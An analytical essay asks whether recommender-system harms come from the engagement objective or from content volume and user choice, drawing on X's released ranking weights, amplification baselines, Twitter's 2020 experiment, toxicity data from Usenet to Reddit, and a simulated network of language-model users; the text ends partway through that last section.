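# Whether recommender system harms come from the optimisation objective or from content volume and user choice

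## How a recommender chooses content, and the two explanations of its harms

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a collection too large to look through. Recommender systems choose what appears on the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page, the Facebook feed, the default timeline on X (formerly Twitter) and the rows of titles on Netflix. They determine much of what billions of people read and watch, and critics have blamed them for many harms, from political hatred to evenings wasted on the phone.

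There are two rival explanations for the harms of recommender systems. The first is that they come from the objective, the quantity the software is built to maximise. On most platforms this is predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. The second is that they come from the volume of posts and users' free choices among them, so much the same harms would occur under almost any ordering.

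### From the pool to the feed

X makes a convenient example, because on 13 August 2026 the company released the code of its For You feed together with the numbers that the code uses. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes the company's head of product, Keith Coleman, saying that outsiders can even run parts of it themselves. (X did hold some things back. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules stay private. Nor can an outsider confirm that the published code is the code on X's servers.)

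A recommender starts with a candidate pool, which is all the items it could show a user at a given moment. On X, the pool contains millions of posts, too many for a large model to process each time someone opens the app. A step called retrieval, which takes less computation, first cuts the pool to a shortlist. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts for ones that fit the user's history. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the code, puts the shortlist at a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

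Then comes ranking, the step that scores the remaining items and orders them for one user. A larger model looks at the user's past behaviour and predicts, for each post, about sixty separate things: how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mark it "not interested", report it, and so on. The model makes no prediction of "quality" or "relevance" as such. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predicted engagement probabilities, which in symbols is

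$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a \, p_a(u,i)$$

where *u* is the user, *i* is the post, *a* runs over the possible actions, $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action *a* on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight that the company has given to that action.

The Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the August weights in some detail. In the example below, two posts compete for the same user. Post A is a friend's account of repairing a bicycle, and Post B is a stranger's angry post about the supporters of a rival party. The weights are X's, but the probabilities are invented.

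| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0250 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.2% | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
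| Score | | | 0.0595 | | 0.1219 |

Post B scores twice as high as Post A, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it, twice as likely to dismiss it and five times as likely to report it. This is because the user is more likely to reply to it, and a predicted reply carries ten times the weight of a predicted like.

Small changes in the predictions can reverse this ranking, though. If the predicted chance of a "not interested" on Post B rises from 0.2% to 0.35%, Post B drops just below Post A. The table also leaves out most of the sixty terms. At least one of these isn't small, since each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. If the code applies that figure to plain seconds, about sixteen extra predicted seconds of viewing on Post A would put it on top.

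The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and nobody's actual reports or likes enter the sum. The claim that spread after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore mistaken. Antipov explains that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the report term would have no effect without a very large negative weight.

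The code then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower Post B's score to 0.0914. It also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If the user and the bicycle friend follow each other, Post A's score rises to 0.1345 and it ranks first. X's choice of that one weight reverses the order even though the posts and predictions haven't changed.

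A last step spreads similar posts apart. The system selects 50 posts, a separate set of visibility rules removes any that are forbidden, and about 35 reach the screen. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to those posts. Whether a user sees a violent post therefore depends partly on rules unrelated to predicted engagement.

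X keeps changing the weights. Mick, a user who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November 2026. The weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times.

What the company counts as engagement has also changed. The first ranking formula Twitter published, in 2023, apparently did not predict how long a user would pause on a post. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that ranking by such involuntary signals favours trashy content that people can't help staring at. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time. In October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced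 a ranking model that predicts viewing time better and a retrieval model that searches for posts people read to the end. The objective therefore affects which posts are shortlisted as well as how they are ranked.

### The harms at issue

People who complain about recommenders are often complaining about different things, and evidence about one of them may say little about the rest.

One complaint is that users see extreme or false content, such as a conspiracy video or an invented quotation, whether or not they believe it. Another is hostility between groups, where people come to dislike or fear those of a different politics, ethnicity or religion. Even true posts can produce this hostility, depending on which ones people see.

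People also regret some of their use of recommender systems, which reflects a gap between their revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is what a person's clicks, views and shares suggest they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Somebody who watches two hours of car crashes and wishes they hadn't has a revealed preference for car crashes and a stated preference against them. For a long time, researchers hardly measured this gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's feed, found almost no earlier work on how well ranking algorithms satisfied stated preferences compared with a simple baseline such as a chronological feed. More recently, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found X's feed treated outrage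 as a sign of interest.

Finally, some harm falls on third parties, such as a person whom a crowd attacks because of a rumour that spread online. The victim may never have used the app, and the people who passed on the rumour may be happy with their feeds. A recommender that gave every user exactly what they wanted on reflection would therefore eliminate regretted use, almost by definition, but might not make third parties any safer.

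### Two explanations

The two explanations attribute the harms to different parts of the scoring formula. The company chooses the weights *w*, the model learns the probabilities *p* from users' past behaviour, and the posts *i* come from whoever is posting. According to the objective explanation, the harms come from *w*, because platforms reward reactions and anger gets reactions, so a company that rewarded something else would do less damage. According to the explanation from volume and choice, they come from *i* and *p*, because a large enough pool always contains appalling material, and plenty of people will look for it, stare at it and share it however a company sets its weights.

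The three can't be fully separated. What a user did last month depends partly on what the feed showed them, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommenders can change what users want. But the division is still useful because the two explanations call for different remedies. If the objective causes the harms, the remedy is to replace it, and companies or regulators should be debating what to replace it with. If the harms come from volume and choice, changing the objective will take a great deal of effort and achieve little, and other remedies will be needed, such as limits on what people can post or how far posts can spread.

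*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) blamed the optimisation objective for recommender harms. It was written for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon argued that platforms optimise what is easy to measure, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users, and that these metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. By their account, thousands of engineers and a good part of the world's computing power go into raising these metrics, and the result is addictive software with poorly measured side effects, including damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. They wanted recommenders to aim at what a user would choose with more information and more time to think.

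Vendrov and Nixon also estimated the size of the problem. People were spending about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations made those hours 1% better for users, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years annually (each is a year of life in full health). The hours are a reasonable estimate, but the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon said the answer could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

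Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that they had given very little reason to believe in the harms. Of the four links supporting the claim, two led to news articles, which he disregarded. The third led to a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, which as far as he could see did not show harm to relationships. The last led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and he said that email could just as easily be to blame for that effect as recommenders. He was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders are harmful. He worried that someone who changes a system used by billions without a clear problem to fix can't know whether the change will help or hurt.

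Shah found another story more compelling. People now see examples of bad behaviour by the "other" side that have been selected from hundreds of millions of people, where once the selection was from thousands, and human intuitions are not calibrated for that. On this account global reach and constant recording do the work, and no particular objective is needed. He also drew attention to an argument about WhatsApp, put to the technology critic Tristan Harris in an interview: the messaging service had no recommender, yet it too had bad outcomes, so perhaps recommenders were not the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and blamed it for lynchings. Shah's complaint was that this counted against Harris's own position. (It does show that one of the harms can occur without ranking. It doesn't show that ranking adds nothing where there is some.)

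Vendrov conceded the point about evidence, writing that he had come round to the same view over the previous year and should have been clearer about his uncertainty. The essay now carries a note, dated 18 October 2021, saying that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders is weak and speculative. The concession only partly weakened the essay, because its main argument was that work on recommenders would teach researchers how to align more powerful AI systems.

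He still defended the remedy, arguing that some changes would very probably do good even if recommenders cause no particular problem: optimising for the judgements users make after reflection, letting users say in ordinary language what they want, and opening the systems to outside researchers. Shah replied that each could go wrong. A company can afford to collect only so many reflective judgements, and a model trained on too few might give a high score to something dreadful that was absent from its training data. People asked to reflect might reject all their "unvirtuous" fun and then stop using the product. If they could search in ordinary language, they might look for evidence that their opponents are awful, which would make polarisation worse.

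Neither man had measurements, and Shah said he would want to spend far more time checking his own explanation before building a career on it. Their exchange left two plausible hypotheses and a reasonable complaint that people were far too confident in one of them.

A recommender's effect can only be measured against a baseline, which is the alternative feed, or absence of a feed, with which it is compared. Two other readers of the essay used different baselines. One, who worked on Netflix's recommender, did not know what it would mean for the system to be "aligned" with its users, but was certain that people prefer its suggestions to randomly chosen titles. The other had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, because they led to more time on YouTube than that person wanted, and proposed that users should at least be better off than if the recommender did not exist. Amplification,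 which means exposure to or consumption of some kind of content above its level under a stated baseline, also depends on the baseline chosen. The same feed can amplify angry posts compared with a chronological list of friends' updates and reduce exposure to them compared with a list of the day's most-shared posts.

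## What it means to call the objective, the volume or the user's choice the cause

The claim that an algorithm causes a harm needs a baseline too. Most people who make this claim say that the algorithm "amplifies" something without naming a baseline.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, found three meanings of "amplification" in proposed laws and policy papers. Some people meant that a post reached more people than it would have under another design. Some meant only that the platform had shown the post. Others meant that the user hadn't asked for the post or couldn't tell why it had appeared. Only the first meaning, which compares one design with another, involves a claim about cause.

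The version based on what users asked for can also lead to odd rules. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have exempted feeds whose order is obvious to a reasonable user, and it listed sorting by number of views among its examples. Sorting by views is a crude form of engagement ranking, so a platform could have qualified for the exemption while showing every user the most-viewed posts first.

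EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) still calls the concept poorly defined and inconsistently documented. Meanwhile, four German cases against X, TikTok, Amazon and Meta test how far platforms are responsible for what their systems make visible.

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) defined amplification more strictly, as the change in how widely some content spreads when one algorithm replaces another and user behaviour stays constant. They proposed measuring spread in impressions, the number of times people see a post, because users have little control over which posts appear. Behaviour is hard to keep constant because people adjust to a new feed, in some experiments over three to six months, so an effect measured in the first week may differ from the effect a year later.

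### Four baselines

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It holds constant whom the user follows and what those accounts post. But it isn't neutral, because an account that posts forty times a day gets forty times the space of one that posts once. Stray and colleagues also say that a chronological feed has no defence against spam and can contain more "borderline" content than a more sophisticated ranking would. The baseline doesn't suit YouTube or Spotify, where a list of every new upload would be useless.

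Comparing the two feeds on X poses a further difficulty, because they differ in both the pool of accounts and the ranking. According to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of both feeds, the chronological feed contains only accounts the user follows, while the For You feed also includes strangers.

Which accounts a user follows can also depend on what the ranking showed them earlier. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), simulated 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. In each round the ranking showed users the posts closest to their own interests, except that it gave a few favoured accounts a bonus. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the favoured accounts' exposure in the ranked feed with their exposure in a chronological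 one. If the bonus had stayed the same, they measured no amplification, however large the bonus was, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. If there had been no bonus in the earlier rounds, the same measurement would have shown a large bonus giving them about four times as much exposure. And if the bonus had recently shrunk, the platform appeared to be suppressing the favoured accounts. Real people choose whom to follow more carefully than this, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how large the error is on any actual platform.

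A random feed takes the company's preferences out of the ordering, but someone still has to decide what to draw from. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used, in effect, a random draw from everything that a participant's followed accounts had published. This holds the followed accounts constant, as a chronological feed does, and it gives frequent posters the same advantage. A random feed is useful for finding out how much harmful material the pool contains before any ranking. It is also dull, and people would presumably spend less time on it. A comparison of harmful posts per hundred views would then miss any harm that comes from the extra hours people spend on a more interesting feed. (Researchers have run trials of both random and chronological feeds on real users.)

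A third possibility is to rank the same pool for another objective, changing only the weights in the scoring formula and keeping the users and filters the same. This is the most direct test of the objective explanation, but it misses the effects of anything the two rankings share. Both choose among posts that people wrote under the old objective, and both rely on predictions learned from behaviour under it. A short trial could therefore find a small difference even if the old objective had done a lot of damage over the years. The result also depends on which objective replaces the old one. Ranking by what users say they want might be better than ranking by replies even if ranking by likes is not.

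The explanation from volume and choice suggests a baseline in which people choose freely from the whole catalogue, with the catalogue and their tastes held constant. Nobody can look through millions of items, so researchers have to simulate this baseline, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or find something close to it. Hosanagar and Miller, in *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, cite a study of web browsing by Flaxman, Goel and Rao that compared news from automated aggregators with news people found by going directly to sites they had chosen. For hard news, the aggregators' selection was less politically one-sided, so by that comparison the algorithm improved matters. The free-choice baseline is weakened by the possibility that people's habits may themselves come from earlier recommendations. It also attributes a harm to the user whenever the user would have found the material alone, even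 if the recommender could easily have put something better first.

### What Twitter measured in 2020

Twitter once had an unusually good baseline. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, most of them Twitter employees, compared this group with another 4% who had the ranked feed. (The journal version appeared in January 2022.) They examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between 1 April and 15 August 2020. Their measure of amplification amounts to

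$$A(T)=\left(\frac{R_{\text{ranked}}(T)/N_{\text{ranked}}}{R_{\text{chron}}(T)/N_{\text{chron}}}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

where *T* is a set of tweets, *R* is the number of people in a group who encountered at least one of them, and *N* is the size of the group. An encounter meant that at least half of the tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. A value of 0% means equal reach in both groups, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

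All the major parties were above zero, some above 200%. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). Germany was the exception, with no statistically significant difference.

However, when Huszár and colleagues calculated the figure for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking gives two politicians from the same party 100 extra readers each. The party's reach grows by 100 if those readers are the same people, and by 200 if they are all different. So even with one platform, one period and one baseline, whether Twitter "amplified the right" depends on whether you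 measure reach for whole parties or for individual politicians.

The study also found that where far-left or far-right parties had substantial representation, ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties, contrary to a common belief about extremism. This finding concerns elected politicians and may not hold for angry posts in general. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which also used a chronological baseline on Twitter, later found that engagement ranking amplified hostility towards political opponents.

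Moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one coincided with a large increase in politicians' reach, but the results don't show which part of the ranked feed was responsible. The ranked feed included some tweets from accounts that users didn't follow, so the two feeds differed in which tweets they drew on as well as in how they ordered them. If Canadians reacted more to Conservative tweets, one could blame the objective for rewarding reactions, the users for reacting, or the politicians for learning what gets a reaction. Huszár and colleagues left the mechanism open and mentioned the parties' different strategies as a possible explanation.

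The control group wasn't isolated from the ranking either, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had passed on. This probably made the measured differences too small. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem with controlled experiments on recommenders. Twitter had also been using the differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing. The percentages describe Twitter's feed in the middle of 2020, and X has since replaced the code.

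### When two causes work together

Some difficulties would remain even with better experiments. Suppose we could run a platform with a small or a large pool of posts, and with neutral or engagement ranking, and count the harmful posts in every 100 views. These figures are invented.

| | Neutral ranking | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 1 | 2 |
| Large pool | 2 | 6 |

Going from the small pool with neutral ranking to the large pool with engagement ranking adds 5 harmful views per 100. The larger pool and engagement ranking each add 1 on their own. The remaining 3 appear only when both are present, which statisticians call an interaction. This could happen, for example, if the large pool contains a few very nasty posts that neutral ranking rarely shows but engagement ranking places near the top.

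Neither the growth of the pool nor the change of ranking can be singled out as the main cause here, because the contribution of each depends on which comes first. The first change adds 1 to the count, and the second then adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 2.5, but that even split is a convention for sharing out the interaction and doesn't correspond to anything in the platform. Undoing one change at a time doesn't identify a main cause either. Restoring neutral ranking brings the count down from 6 to 2, and so does shrinking the pool, so each remedy removes 80% of the increase and the two percentages add up to 160%.

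It is sometimes possible to say which factor is mainly responsible. If the large pool with neutral ranking had produced 1 harmful view, and the small pool with engagement ranking had produced 5, ranking would account for 4 or 5 of the 5 extra views, whichever factor was changed first. The question is hard to answer when the interaction between the factors is large, and a study that varies only one factor can't detect an interaction.

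Hosanagar and Miller produced a more extreme case in a simulation. They placed imaginary consumers from two political camps on a map of tastes and compared two recommenders. One always suggested the item most popular among a user's ten closest matches. The other picked at random from those matches' items, favouring popular ones. After 500 rounds, they took every pair of consumers who had consumed the same item and calculated the share with one member from each camp. Switching to the randomised recommender raised this share from 44% to 47% when the camps' tastes overlapped, but cut it from 43% to 13% when tastes were polarised. The model is very simple, but it shows that one change to an algorithm can have opposite effects on two populations.

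Their chapter is about "filter bubbles", the idea that personalised feeds keep people away from opposing views. It divides the possible causes into mathematics, data and people, and applies this division to a 2015 study in which Facebook's researchers followed the news of 10.1 million American users through each stage of selection. The figures below give the share of stories from the other political side.

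| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by randomly chosen users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown by Facebook's ranking | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked by the user | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, the choice of friends accounts for 21 of the 24 points lost, ranking for 2 and clicks for 1. For conservatives, the choice of friends accounts for 5 of the 10 points lost, ranking for 1 and clicks for 4. Hosanagar and Miller conclude that the algorithm made the bubble slightly worse.

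That is a fair reading of the table, and it is evidence against attributing the whole filter bubble to ranking. But the figure for ranking is small partly because ranking came after friends had already narrowed down the stories. The same ranking applied to a random pool might have removed far more. Facebook also suggests friends, so it may be responsible for some of the narrowing at the friends stage. In terms of the invented example, the study observed only the cells along one path through the table.

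### Change, responsibility and wrong

People who argue about whether to blame the algorithm tend to treat three questions as one: what would change the outcome, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone wronged the user.

Comparing outcomes with a baseline shows only what would change them, not who ought to act. In the invented example, either remedy brings the harmful views down to 2. Changing the weights might take a company a day, whereas shrinking the pool might mean silencing thousands of people who had posted nothing harmful. Those are good reasons of effort and fairness to start with the weights, but they would be just as good if the pool had caused most of the harm.

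Daphne Keller's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) describes a popular argument that platforms aren't responsible for what their users say but are responsible for what they choose to amplify. How much responsibility this gives a platform depends on the meaning of "amplify". If it means "show", the platform is responsible for everything it shows, and if it means "show more than some baseline would", its responsibility changes with the baseline.

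Responsibility can also fall on someone other than whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021), in *Automated Trouble*, describe a German far-right group, Reconquista Germanica, whose members simultaneously posted the same hashtags to get them onto Twitter's trends list. A different rule for choosing trends might have stopped them, but most people would still blame the group first, and then perhaps Twitter for using a rule so easy to exploit. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith count a harm as algorithmic if algorithms caused it "in part or in full", which is a sensible way to collect cases but doesn't determine who deserves most of the blame.

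Whether anyone wronged the user is a further question. Facebook once showed a man an automatic "year in review" album that featured a picture of his child, who had recently died. The album, which he hadn't asked for, plainly hurt him. Whether the company wronged him depends on what it owes to people whose photographs it reuses, which a comparison with a chronological feed can't settle. A user can also have a real complaint without measurable harm, for example if a company inferred his interests from data he never agreed to share.

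### Satisfied users and injured strangers

Users may contribute to harm even when nobody has wronged them. Suppose people in a town are angry with a local man and somebody posts his address. Five thousand residents want to see every post about him. They aren't clicking compulsively, and the next morning they would still say the feed had shown them what they wanted. Some of them go to his house and attack him.

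This recommender scores high on any measure of user satisfaction, whether it uses revealed or stated preferences, because no such measure includes the man. Joining the platform wouldn't help him, because even if his own feed were excellent, the danger would still come from other people's feeds. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning that it falls on someone outside the exchange that produced it.

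Better-informed users would not solve the problem here. The address is correct and the people at the door meant to go there, so more accurate information makes them more dangerous. Better information would have helped if they had been acting on a false rumour and would have lost interest on learning the truth.

The users and the victims were also different people in two cases that reached the US Supreme Court, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Families of people killed in Islamic State attacks tried to hold platforms liable for the group's content, but the people who watched that content may have been satisfied with their recommendations.

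For overtly harmful material, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people see it. This makes sense from the victim's point of view. The danger to the man in the town depends on how many angry people have his address, even if a chronological feed would have shown it to just as many. The count measures that danger, but somebody would still have to choose a baseline to find out whether a different objective would have reduced it.

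## What a larger pool of content does by itself

The number of views of harmful content on a platform tends to rise as the platform grows, even if its users behave no worse. Suppose one post in ten million explains how to poison a neighbour's dog. The chance that a pool of 10,000 posts contains at least one such post is about 0.1%. A pool of 100 million would contain ten on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000.

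Moderators can't remove every post that breaks the rules. If users write 500 million posts a day and 0.1% of them break the rules, moderators who catch 99% of those still miss 5,000 a day. If they also wrongly delete one in a thousand acceptable posts, they delete about 500,000 acceptable posts a day, roughly as many as the bad posts they catch. Stricter moderation would miss fewer bad posts but delete more acceptable ones.

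In the podcast interview *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), Wiblin and Harris disagreed about how to read such numbers. Harris said that YouTube had recommended videos from Infowars, the outlet of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, 15 billion times. Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube had made in total, since 15 billion might be a small share. Harris agreed that this was a good point, but said that 0.01% of a billion hours watched daily (100,000 hours) is still huge. The share is the right figure for judging whether YouTube favoured Jones, but the count matters more to the parents of children shot at Sandy Hook school, whom believers in Jones's story about the shooting harassed until some had to move house.

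A large pool also gives niche beliefs a larger potential audience. A belief held by one person in 100,000 has no following in a small town, but it has 10,000 potential followers among a billion users. Wiblin suggested that people who think the moon is made of peanut butter would find each other online even without Facebook, because one of them would host a forum. He thought the same of effective altruism, which he doubted could have existed before the internet. Harris answered that setting up a website and attracting visitors is hard work, while Facebook recommends groups to the users most likely to join. People would still need a search engine, a link or a friend to find Wiblin's forum.

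### Reaching further into the tail

A simple model shows how the size of the pool and the method of selection combine. Give every post two numbers. One is its score, which is whatever the selector goes by, and the other is its harmfulness. Suppose that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. The selector picks the post with the highest score out of *n*. Since posts with a score of *s* have an average harmfulness of $\rho s$, the expected harmfulness of the chosen post is

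$$E[H_{\text{top}}]=\rho \, m(n)$$

where *m(n)* is the expected highest score among *n* posts.

| Posts in the pool | Expected top score | Harmfulness of top post, ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |

With a fairly weak correlation of 0.3, increasing the pool from 1,000 posts to a million moves the top post from about one standard deviation above average in harmfulness to about one and a half. The chance that the top post is very harmful rises faster. About 2.3% of all posts are more than two standard deviations above average in harmfulness, but the top post is that harmful about 14% of the time in the smaller pool and about 29% of the time in the larger one.

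If the score is uncorrelated with harmfulness, the top post is on average no more harmful than any other, however large the pool. If the correlation is negative, a larger pool makes the top post less harmful. In this model, then, volume affects harm only through the way posts are selected. A feed that drew posts at random would show the same proportion of harmful posts from a pool of a thousand as from a pool of a million.

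The two factors multiply, so they interact as described in the previous section, but we can still compare their sizes. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.45 in the small pool raises the average as much as making the pool a thousand times larger. Because the top score grows slowly with the size of the pool, a moderate change in the selection criterion can have as much effect as an enormous growth in content.

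Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If extreme scores are more common than the curve implies, the most extreme scores in a large pool will be much further from the average than the model predicts. The model also assumes that a large pool contains the same mix of posts as a small one. That assumption fails if people change what they write to suit the selector.

People can do the selecting instead of software. In a simple example, a million messages are divided among 100,000 people, ten each, and each person forwards only the one that makes them angriest. The 100,000 forwarded messages go out in tens to new people, who do the same, and after six rounds one message is left. If everyone would rank the messages the same way, it is the most enraging of the million, although nobody has read more than ten. Real people disagree about what is enraging and forward messages for other reasons too,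 which weakens the selection. But they can also forward a message to a whole group at once, so successful messages multiply.

A service without a ranking algorithm can therefore still have strong selection of content. Harm on such a service is evidence that the harm doesn't require engagement ranking, but not that volume alone caused it.

### WhatsApp as a control group

Wiblin and Harris discussed this kind of evidence in the WhatsApp exchange that Shah complained about. Wiblin called WhatsApp "kind of like a control group" because conspiracy theories spread there too, without Facebook's ranking.

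Shah's version of the reply is a little hard on Harris, who did offer a mechanism. Harris said that recommendation systems weren't the only issue, and that people also tend to trust what others around them seem to believe, which he called "social proof". Many people in India and Myanmar were going online for the first time and had never learned to ignore chain letters. When they received a picture of a Muslim who had supposedly killed a cow, some believed it, and a crowd might form. Here people select the content themselves by sharing it, without a recommender, so Harris in effect concedes Wiblin's main point.

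Harris also said that such killings in India had risen from five a year to something like a hundred because of WhatsApp. He got the figure from a friend who had worked at Facebook. It is hard to interpret because phone ownership was also growing quickly, and he had no comparable group without WhatsApp. Part of his answer was about Myanmar, where phones came with a Facebook account already installed. Facebook ranks its feed, so that example doesn't belong in a comparison with unranked services.

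WhatsApp is a poor control group for testing the effect of ranking on Facebook because the two differ in other ways that could easily matter. WhatsApp messages come from relatives and neighbours, whom people may believe more readily than strangers, and outsiders can't see most of what circulates. These differences could make WhatsApp as dangerous as a ranked feed even if ranking makes Facebook considerably worse.

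### Toxicity from Usenet to YouTube

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) makes a much larger comparison, using about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest comments come from Usenet, a decentralised system of discussion groups created in 1979, long before engagement ranking. The paper counts a comment as toxic if Perspective API, Google's automatic classifier, scored it above 0.6, which means roughly that six in ten readers would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

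| Platform | Period covered | Toxic share of comments, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Comments on Usenet were about as toxic as those on Facebook and YouTube. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour plays a pivotal role, and the figures are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking created online hostility. They also fit the model's assumption that a larger pool contains much the same mix. The Facebook news collection has over a thousand times as many comments as the Usenet conspiracy collection, but the toxic share is similar, at 6% on Facebook and 5% on Usenet. That amounts to about 22 million toxic comments on Facebook and 14,000 on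 Usenet.

However, these are shares of what people wrote, so the study is good evidence about the content pool but provides very little about how platforms amplified it. If 6% of comments are toxic, a ranking could make toxic comments 20% of what users see, or 2%, and the table would be the same. The data also leave out people who only read.

The toxic share also varies widely within the table. It was 1% in Reddit's science forum and 9% in its news forum, although both run on the same software. The highest shares come from Voat, which had little moderation. Who is in a community, what they discuss and which rules they follow evidently matter a lot. *From toxicity to conformity*, a study of Telegram chats, found that users are more toxic in chats where the other members are more toxic. People may adapt to the other members, or rude people may choose rude chats, which is easier when there are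 many to choose from.

Toxicity in old comments is also harder to measure, because the classifier learned mostly from recent text and may miss insults that were common in the 1990s. Avalle and colleagues tested how missed comments would affect their results and found that only one of the four Usenet collections was sensitive to small error rates. But they were testing the link between toxicity and the length of a discussion, so the measured shares of toxic comments on Usenet could still be too low.

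In almost every collection, longer discussions had a higher proportion of toxic comments. The toxic share stayed mostly level from the beginning of a long discussion to its end, so it is more likely that some subjects attract both long arguments and rude ones than that people get nastier as comments pile up. In the four collections where Avalle and colleagues could estimate users' politics, longer discussions also brought together people with more widely differing views.

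Among comments above the toxicity threshold, the more toxic ones didn't get more likes in any of the collections. In terms of the model, this suggests that selecting by number of replies correlates positively with toxicity, while selecting by likes may not correlate with it at all. If so, the same pool would yield quite different feeds depending on whether a company rewards replies or likes. X's August 2026 weights gave a predicted reply ten times the value of a predicted like.

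### Simulated users without a ranking algorithm

Researchers can't rerun Facebook from its launch without its algorithm, but they can simulate a small social network. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated one with 500 users, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a description based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user saw a timeline of ten posts and some news headlines, and could write a post, repost one or follow someone. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times.

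The users sorted themselves by party. Only about 8% of the links among Democrats and Republicans were between the two parties. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

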